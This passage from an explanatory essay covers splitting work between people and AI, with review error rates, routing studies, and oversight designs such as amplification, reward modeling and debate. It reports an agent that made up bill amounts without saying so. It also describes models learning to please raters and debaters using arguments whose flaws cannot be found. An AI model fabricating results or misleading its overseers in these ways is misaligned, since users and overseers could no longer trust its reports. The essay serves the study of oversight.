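If Ana catches nine out of ten bad results, about 1% of what she accepts is wrong when the system only drafts the itinerary (q = 0.9), and about 22% is wrong for the three-step chain (Q = 0.2565). She checks equally carefully, but she gets far more bad drafts from the chain. To bring the chain's error rate down to the same level as the itinerary's, she would have to miss only about one bad draft in 260.

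She also wouldn't notice the problem from the time she spends, because accepting some bad drafts lets her finish sooner. The chain seems to take 12.1 minutes instead of 15.6. The table compares some alternatives, assuming that she makes no mistakes in her own steps, each check independently catches 90% of bad results, and a rejected draft sends the system back to the start of its chain.

| Arrangement | Ana's time per accepted itinerary | Accepted itineraries that are wrong |
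|---|---|---|
| Ana finds the flights and phones the hotel, and the system drafts | 35.4 minutes | 1% |
| one chain, one check at the end | 12.1 minutes | 22% |
| one chain, with an extra check after the hotel question | 18.5 minutes | 4% |
| one chain, two checks at the end | 20.2 minutes | 3% |
| Ana phones the hotel first, and the system chains the rest | 10.6 minutes | 2% |

With the original order of steps, the division that takes the least time is also the hardest to supervise. An extra check after the hotel question removes most of the errors, and is worth the time if an undetected mistake would be worse for Ana than losing about 34 minutes. Arriving at a hotel full of stairs would be much worse than that. However, the figures for repeated checks are optimistic, since someone who overlooks the stairs once may well overlook them again. If the order can change, phoning first takes less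 time and is easier to supervise.

More reliable AI makes any given chain safer, but it also makes longer chains worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues describe a gradual improvement in AI using two steps, the hotel question and the itinerary. At first a person does both steps, and then the AI takes over the itinerary. When its chance of success at the itinerary reaches about 92%, it becomes cheaper to chain the two steps, but at that point the chain succeeds only about 39% of the time. If the check catches 90% of bad results, this slight improvement in the AI raises the share of accepted results that are wrong from under 1% to about 14%.

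The same thing can happen repeatedly in a long job. If all steps are equally hard and all checks take the same time, the checking time per step for a chain of n steps is tᴬ/(n × qⁿ). This is lowest when the whole chain succeeds about 37% of the time, for any q. The chain that minimizes checking time per step has nine or ten steps when q = 0.9 and about 100 when q = 0.99, but roughly 15% of accepted results are wrong in both cases. The error rate falls only when the chain already covers the whole job and can't grow. For example, a job of 20 steps with q = 0.99 succeeds 82% of the time, and about 2% of accepted results are then wrong. A firm that took these mistakes into account would use shorter chains, but it would have to know how many it was missing.

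### Passing the tests and passing review

Software offers some evidence on how much checks miss, because automatic tests and people often judge the same code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents repair real faults in open-source projects and tests decide whether the repairs succeed. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes.

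Relative to that human baseline, the AI's success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project's main code. Some didn't fix the fault or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The tests weren't meant to measure style, so part of the gap comes from an incomplete specification and part from bugs that the tests missed.

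The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current agents may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human developers normally have. METR does not claim the results show a limit on what AI can do, and expects better instructions could resolve many of the problems.

If only 68% of good changes pass review, the assumption that checks never reject good work is also wrong. Applying the same rejection rate to Ana's chain raises the share of wrong itineraries among those she accepts from 22% to about 30%, because fewer good ones get through. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests are sometimes too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change, so a different solution can fail. METR found this problem in only one of the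 27 issues it checked for it, so it may be uncommon in these projects.

### Who reviews the code

Reviewing code takes time, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Developers who had adopted all the main types of AI coding tool made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code) but published only 30% more releases. The paper attributes the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as review. It estimates that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, so writing more code would not make up for a shortage of reviewers.

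*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change that awaits approval. By April 2026, ten months later, AI was writing about 90% of them. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

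| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

After adjusting for size, the AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than others by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% longer reading. He and colleagues warn that the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways they couldn't measure.

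The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not fall sharply when people reviewed less. But engineers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, and code that works but is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. AI reviewers could be the second check in Ana's table, though they may miss the same things as the AI that wrote the code.

Studies of other projects disagree on whether AI-written code takes longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied were merged faster on average than those from humans, although pull requests from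 four of the agents drew more comments.

Faster merging could mean that the code is easier to approve, or that fewer people look at it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Review by exactly one person other than the author fell from 18.7% to 4.6%. Whether this means less independent checking depends on who counts as the author. The person who started the agent often reviews its work. That person counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but not if the agent is only a tool.

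*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so the true share of unreviewed pull requests is probably lower. But unrecorded reviews can't be used to estimate how many mistakes reviewers catch, and without that estimate nobody can say how long a chain can safely be.

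### Rebuilding a game

Some work can be checked with almost no human effort. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reported that by October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this suits AI agents because software can automatically compare the result with the original. In the strictest form, the rebuilt code has to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game.

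With a check like this, or Lean's kernel for proofs, a low success rate matters much less. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in 100 needs 100 attempts on average, but nobody has to read the 99 failures, because the check rejects wrong results. A longer chain then mainly requires more computing time.

A byte-for-byte match still doesn't show that people can understand the code. The finished program usually contains none of the programmers' comments and few of the names they used, so the AI has to invent them. A function with a misleading name compiles to the same bytes as one with a good name. A hobbyist who wants to add a level to the game needs readable code, and judging readability takes a person's time, as it did for METR's maintainers. Byte matching also can't check the new level, because there is no original to compare it with.

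## Deciding which parts or cases go to whom

Because people check work slowly and miss things, it matters which work the AI gets. Rui's travel agency could have its AI system plan every trip and Rui review them all, or it could send some requests to the system and others to Rui. Most experiments on combining people and AI have tested arrangements like the first, with discouraging results.

### Doing better than either alone

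*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. To test for complementarity, which means that the combination does better than either alone, Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination with whichever of the two had done better alone.

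The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every difference to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI combination scored 2.3 points below the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

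| Comparisons | Number | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| all | 370 | −0.23 |
| deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |
| creating content | 34 | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| human better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| subtasks assigned in advance | 4 | +0.22, not clearly different from zero |

Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 on average, but using whichever of the two was better alone would have helped more.

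In over 95% of the setups, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. In one experiment, the results of this arrangement depended on the task. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they identified birds, an AI that was also right 73% of the time helped people improve from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason is that people who ignore the AI score the same as they would alone. If the AI is more accurate than they are, that score is lower than the AI would get by itself.

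The negative average therefore mostly reflects joint judgement. Only three experiments assigned subtasks in advance, and one of these divided the work by cases. A model classified the images on which its confidence was higher than a person's predicted confidence, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The other two experiments divided a task into parts, and one of them succeeded. In that one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the system then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the other, the AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

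Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, synthesized 420 papers on generative AI only, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

This time, enough experiments had some division of labor to allow a comparison. In those experiments, human-AI combinations did better relative to the stronger party alone than they did in the others (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence for dividing the work, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The result also doesn't show that combinations that divide the work beat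 the stronger party alone.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. Most of the studies didn't tell participants whether their decisions were right. Those that did showed somewhat better results, although the difference is tentative. Rui, by contrast, would eventually hear from customers about hotels with stairs, and could learn from this which of the system's suggestions to distrust.

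### The arithmetic of routing

Routing means sending each case to the human or the AI according to a rule. Suppose the agency's system gets 90% of trips right, Rui gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 72% of trips, only the system on 18%, only Rui on 8%, and neither on 2%. A perfect rule would send Rui the 8% that only he gets right, and the agency would be right on 98% of trips.

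A real rule makes mistakes. If it sends Rui a share h of the trips that only he gets right and a share f of the trips that only the system gets right, the agency's accuracy is

0.90 + 0.08h − 0.18f

The remaining trips don't affect accuracy, because Rui and the system are both right or both wrong. The rule therefore helps only if h is more than 2.25 times f. For example, the system might state how confident it is in each itinerary, and the agency might send Rui the doubtful ones. If these include three quarters of the trips that only Rui gets right (h = 0.75) and a tenth of those that only the system gets right (f = 0.1), accuracy rises to 94.2%. But if the stated confidence is unrelated to who is right, h equals f and routing lowers accuracy, to 87.5% if Rui gets a random quarter of the trips.

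The table shows the same rule (h = 0.75, f = 0.1) in three situations. In the second, Rui gets right only a fifth of the cases the system gets wrong, perhaps because both miss an obscure visa requirement.

| Situation | Only Rui right | Only the system right | Perfect routing | This rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| system 90%, Rui 80%, independent errors | 8% | 18% | 98% | 94.2% |
| the same accuracies, mostly shared errors | 2% | 12% | 92% | 90.3% |
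| system 97%, Rui 80%, independent errors | 2.4% | 19.4% | 99.4% | 96.9% |

Shared errors remove nearly all the gain. In the last row, using the rule gives the agency slightly worse results than the system alone, even though the rule sorts trips as well as before. An agency that upgrades its system therefore has to retest its routing rule. The better system may also be better at detecting its own mistakes, which would raise h or lower f.

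A person who sees the AI's answer and decides whether to follow it is also assigning each case to themselves or the AI. If human and AI errors were independent, always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 95% accuracy in the bird experiment and 88% with the hotel reviews. Participants did well with the birds, at 90%, but reached only 69% with the reviews.

Besides accuracy, routing whole cases has the advantage that Rui doesn't have to follow the system's work on the trips it plans. If a trip goes wrong, the agency also knows whether Rui or the system planned it, though the routing rule can be at fault if it assigned the trip to the wrong planner.

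### Learning to defer

Researchers have tried to train AI systems to do the routing. Letting a model hand off a case whenever it is unsure ignores who gets the case next. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about a trip and Rui is right about such trips only half the time, the model should keep it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras and colleagues, 2017) introduced learning to defer, a method that takes the next decision-maker into account. The model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person, and training rewards it for the accuracy of the combined output, including the person's decisions, which it doesn't control.

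In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Training requires only a sample of the expert's past decisions.

The classifier can also specialize in the cases people find hard. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the benefit of training it to do this instead of to minimize its average error. Suppose half the agency's requests are city breaks, where Rui is right 65% of the time, and half are multi-stop trips, where he is right 95% of the time. With a system that is 90% accurate on both, the agency does best to give Rui the multi-stop trips, and is right 92.5% of the time. A system that is 99% accurate on city breaks and 70% on multi-stop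 trips has a lower average accuracy, 84.5%, but the agency would be right 97% of the time with it, because Rui handles the multi-stop trips anyway.

Finding a good pair of functions can be difficult. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang et al., 2023) shows that earlier methods can miss a good division even when a simple, error-free one exists. It also proves that finding a simple pair with few errors is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that does it quickly for every dataset. The paper offers an exact method for moderate amounts of data and an approximate one that did well in its tests.

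All these methods depend on the person's record. If Rui stops planning city breaks because they always go to the system, he may get worse at planning them, and the agency collects no new data that would show this.

### Radiologists who see the AI's opinion

Researchers have tested both routing and joint judgement with medical professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the reason for the X-ray. The AI had only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

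The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's and took 4% longer per patient, but they did not become more accurate on average. The estimates helped when the AI confidently ruled out a condition and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists more accurate.

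Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists made two mistakes in using the AI's estimates. They gave them too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist think pneumonia is three times as likely as not, and the same shadow leads the AI to the same odds. If the AI has detected nothing else, the odds should stay at three to one. A radiologist who began with even odds and counts the two estimates as separate evidence would multiply them and arrive at nine to one. In the researchers' model, underweighting the AI would by itself only reduce the benefit of using it, but double counting can leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI estimate at all.

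The researchers then used their data to calculate the best way to assign cases based on the AI's estimate. Each case could go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who saw the estimate. They found that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. This supports dividing cases between them over having them judge cases together, but the study did not test the arrangement in a hospital. The calculation also assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the estimate. The potential gain is limited in any case, because the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and even an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have been more accurate than only 86%.

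Language models have produced a similar pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, an AI system and a clinician each made a diagnosis, and the system then wrote a synthesis noting where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial was too small to show that the AI alone was better than clinicians working with it, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's diagnoses.

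Joint judgement also protects poorly against a bad system. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly help.

### One radiologist or two

Breast cancer screening has provided a large practical test of routing. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The AI scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according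 to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The AI therefore decided how much human attention each woman's images received, but never cleared anyone by itself. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the rule could reduce the number of readings by half at most. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial's interim analysis in 2023 found a 44% reduction in reading workload, close to that limit.

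The main risk was that a single radiologist would miss more cancers. The trial measured this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| healthy women whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

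Gommers and colleagues established that the rate of interval cancers with AI was not more than 20% higher than without it, the limit they had set in advance. The trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction that some headlines announced, because the difference is about 11 cases between two groups of 53,000, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer cases with AI to 18% more. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers.

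The trial tested routing together with another use of the AI, helping radiologists detect suspicious findings, so the extra detections may not have come from routing. Routing alone might have saved the same amount of work but found fewer cancers. Still, the two uses together roughly halved the work without making screening less accurate, which is a more practical goal than beating the better of the two parties on every image.

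### Adding up diagnoses

People and AI can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a formula can then combine those answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses from doctors on an online platform, covering 2,133 written cases, with diagnoses from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

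Each doctor or model listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The first diagnosis on a list earned one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate doctors or that model had been on other cases, then added up the points for each diagnosis. Two lists may use different names for the same disease, so software matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary.

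Combining one doctor with one model gave better results than either alone, and mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models, even though the five models together outperformed 85% of individual doctors. The combinations did better because doctors and models made different mistakes.

In the study, doctors and the model tended to miss the same diagnoses. The model that missed fewest left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual doctors listed it in about 30% of those. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, so if the errors had been independent, they would have caught about half of the model's misses. At least one of the two lists therefore included the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, which is ten points more than the model's list alone but less than the roughly 83% expected with independent errors.

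The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding a doctor helped the best of them least, so current models would probably gain less from one. Zöller and colleagues also warn that the platform may favor educational cases over common, simple ones, so real clinics should expect smaller improvements.

As a cheaper alternative to asking several doctors about every patient, Zöller and colleagues mention asking a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a certain disease, the AI is right 90% of the time, each doctor is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The first doctor and the AI are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%, and the second doctor settles 80% of the disagreements correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.8, or 92.8%, with an average of 1.26 doctors per patient. This scheme doesn't use the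 AI's stated confidence, so it is useful when that confidence is uninformative. It can't catch errors that the first doctor and the AI share.

### Steps that agents can program

Dividing a task between humans and AI by parts requires knowing which is better at each step. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 office tasks, such as analyzing a budget or designing a web page. They hired three professionals for each task and ran four agents on every task, for 48 human and 64 agent attempts. Software then grouped the recorded clicks and keystrokes into steps with a recognizable purpose, so that the researchers could compare the human and agent steps.

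| Kind of work | Success of people | Average success of agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| computation and administration | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |

People did better on average in every category, so a manager who cared only about success would have given all the work to people. But agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed successfully. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39.

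The agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, where people used visual tools. Wang and colleagues therefore propose dividing work by how programmable each step is, and distinguish three levels:

- Readily programmable steps, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, have a dependable solution in code. These should go to agents.
- Half programmable steps have a solution in code, but it bypasses the tools people use. An agent might write a web page directly, for example, when a person would draw it in a design program. The researchers leave open whether agents should get better at coding around these tools or learn to use them.
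- Less programmable steps depend on seeing, and no program does them reliably. An example is reading the amounts from photographed bills, which people did easily. These should stay with people for now.

Like Fitts's list, this classification covers capability but not how the steps are connected, so it would leave out savings like those from Ana's chain. It will also need revising as agents' vision improves.

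Wang and colleagues tried such a division on data analysis tasks that one agent, Manus, had failed. In their example, Manus got stuck looking for files. After a person found them, Manus completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone. The split was clean because the person only had to supply a folder of files. But one example task is little evidence of a general gain. The researchers also chose it because Manus had failed, and Manus happened to fail at one early step that a person could easily take over. They did not test other places to divide the work.

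The professionals were free to use AI, and about a dozen of the 48 did. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who had it do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and fixing its work. This seems to favor delegating particular steps, but only about three people delegated the whole task, and the researchers note that people who did so tended to have less expertise.

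One agent that could not read the photographed bills made up plausible amounts, put them in a spreadsheet, and did not mention it. Hidden failures like this are a problem for any routing rule, because the agent's reports can't show which steps a person should take over.

The agents in these comparisons date from 2025, and newer ones may lack some of their weaknesses. The 2026 meta-analysis gives an idea of what newer agents can do, because AI agents carried out most of it. Vaccaro and colleagues specified in advance which experiments to include and how to analyze them. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 family then screened 15,495 records, read the papers that seemed relevant, and extracted the numbers. Reading papers to judge whether they qualify would hardly count as readily programmable under Wang and colleagues' classification.

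To check the work, the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audited another 30. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after a full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if one paper in 20 contained such an error, a sample of 30 would include none of those papers about a fifth of the time. The reported result also covers only these numbers, not whether the agents correctly identified which experiments had divided the labor.

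## Oversight designs that depend on divided work

Researchers could check the AI agents' work on the 2026 meta-analysis by sampling, because a person can read one paper and compare it with what the agent recorded. Other work is much harder to judge. If an AI system designs a city's transit network, even an expert may not be able to tell from the plans whether a rival design would serve the city better, and finding out could take ten years of running trains. This is a particular problem in training because developers often train models on people's ratings of their output. If the raters can't tell good work from bad, the model learns to produce whatever looks good to them.

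Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided, and many of them divide the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the general plan, which is to split a hard-to-judge task into subtasks that are easier to judge, have people check those, and use their judgements to assess the whole task. The plan relies on factored cognition, the idea that Ought explored with its relay of programmers. Three designs from 2018 apply it differently. Iterated amplification splits the question, recursive reward modeling splits the evaluation of the answer, and debate splits an argument about the answer and has a person judge only one piece.

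### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the following procedure.

1. A person gets a question that is too hard to answer alone, and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person can ask several, and can base later ones on earlier answers.
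3. The person uses these answers to answer the original question.
4. The model trains on many pairs of original questions and final answers, until it can give similar answers by itself.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no help from it and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to copy those answers, each further round in effect adds a level to a tree of questions. If the person always asks four subquestions, after five more rounds the model imitates a tree with 4⁵ = 1,024 questions at the bottom, although nobody combines more than four answers at a time. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

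In one of the tests, 64 items were shuffled the same way up to 63 times, and the model had to find where a given item ended up. To find its position after eight shuffles, one can ask where it is after four, and then where an item starting there would be after four more. Once the model can answer for four shuffles, it can therefore help answer for eight, and then for 16. On this and four similar tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program split the questions instead of a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the tests don't show whether people can split real questions.

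Amplification needs questions that break into smaller ones, each answerable without the rest, and a person who can combine the answers. For the transit network, the subquestions might cover costs, usefulness to different groups of passengers, and risks. Costs and usefulness interact while someone is designing the network, but much less when someone is comparing two finished plans. Amplification can handle sequential links, since later questions can use earlier answers. Reciprocal links, like those between Ana's flights and her hotel, could take many rounds of questions.

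Christiano and colleagues point out that dividing the work doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from. But training keeps only the final answers and discards the tree of subquestions, so the model may learn to reach those answers in a completely different way. If the trained model then gives a wrong answer, nobody can trace the mistake to a particular subquestion.

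### Recursive reward modeling

In reward modeling, a user rates an AI system's output, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the system trains to get high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends this to work that the user can't rate alone. The user first trains a helper on a simpler task with ordinary reward modeling. The helper then assists the user in rating a more capable system, which can become a helper for rating the next one.

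The main example is an AI system that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole book to rate each draft, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The user rates the novel from these reports. Each helper's task is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers by rating their reports.

This design requires that the evaluation can be divided, but the work itself need not be. The system can write the novel in one piece, with every chapter depending on every other. Evaluation also has to be easier than production. It often is, but yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because judging a bare answer may be as hard as finding it. Leike and colleagues reply that an explanation of the answer is usually easier to judge than to produce. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*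 (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging evidence that a critique is easier to judge than the work it criticizes.

The split must also cover every aspect of the evaluation. If no helper checks whether the ending contradicts the beginning, nothing discourages the system from producing contradictions, and it may introduce them if that improves the prose. A link between two parts is easy to omit because it belongs to neither. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects the division leaves out. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow or shrink as each system helps to train the next.

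### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge in a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The design depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, debaters trained to win would learn to be honest.

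Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to consider only how long a passport takes. The debaters could have discussed beaches or the weather, but each chose the point it expected to decide the matter. With four possible statements at each of five turns, the judge sees only one of 1,024 possible debates.

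Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how this saves work. Suppose one debater, the defender, states how many of the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million) are prime. The defender must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, so the other debater, the challenger, picks that half and the process repeats. After 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The challenger's choices work like the clicks in Simon's defective safe, which let the burglar set one dial at a time.

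Debate therefore works only if every false claim splits into parts that include a false one, and the challenger can find it. The judge must also understand how the parts combine. This is easy when the parts are added, but Irving and colleagues were unsure what would happen with questions that require weighing many kinds of evidence. Debate can be much shorter than amplification for choosing among many options. To find the best of 1,024 vacation spots by comparing pairs, amplification needs a tree with ten levels, while in a debate one side names a spot and the other wins by naming a better one.

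Debate also works better when the debaters' claims stay fixed. In a small test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. When given six random pixels instead, the judge recognized 59.4% of the digits. The honest program won 88.9% of the debates when its opponent had to name a digit at the start, but only 74.4% when its opponent could change its answer during the debate.

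In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge has to read. Suppose the defender writes out every step of a computation with 2²⁰ elementary logical operations, and the challenger points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation, two for its inputs and one for its result. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step.

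### How errors add up

In an amplification tree, many answers may have to be right. Suppose 100 nodes (questions in the tree) must all be answered correctly, each is answered wrongly 1% of the time, and errors at different nodes are independent. The probability that all 100 answers are right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

One remedy is to have three copies of the model answer each question and take the majority answer. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and all 100 nodes are right about 97% of the time. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting does not help. The table also shows the full tree with four branches at each node and five levels, which has 1,365 nodes counting the original question and all intermediate nodes.

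| Chance that all nodes are right | 100 nodes | 1,365 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| one answer per node, or three with fully shared errors | 37% | 0.0001% |
| majority of three, half of the errors shared | 60% | 0.1% |
| majority of three, independent errors | 97% | 67% |

Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share many errors. Doctors and language models missed many of the same diagnoses, even though they have much less in common than copies do. Voting among copies may therefore help far less than the bottom row suggests.

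Some trees are less fragile. Suppose the answer is the majority vote of 100 nodes, all of which should output yes. About half of them would have to be wrong to change the answer, which almost never happens if each node errs independently 1% of the time. How a tree combines its nodes' outputs can therefore matter more than how reliable each node is.

In a debate, the judge makes only one decision, at the end, so a 1% error rate in judging adds about one percentage point to the error rate of the whole process. But this holds only if the debaters direct the judge to the point that determines the correct answer.

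### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on a project that tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague claim and decide later what it meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate, although both know that the conclusion is false.

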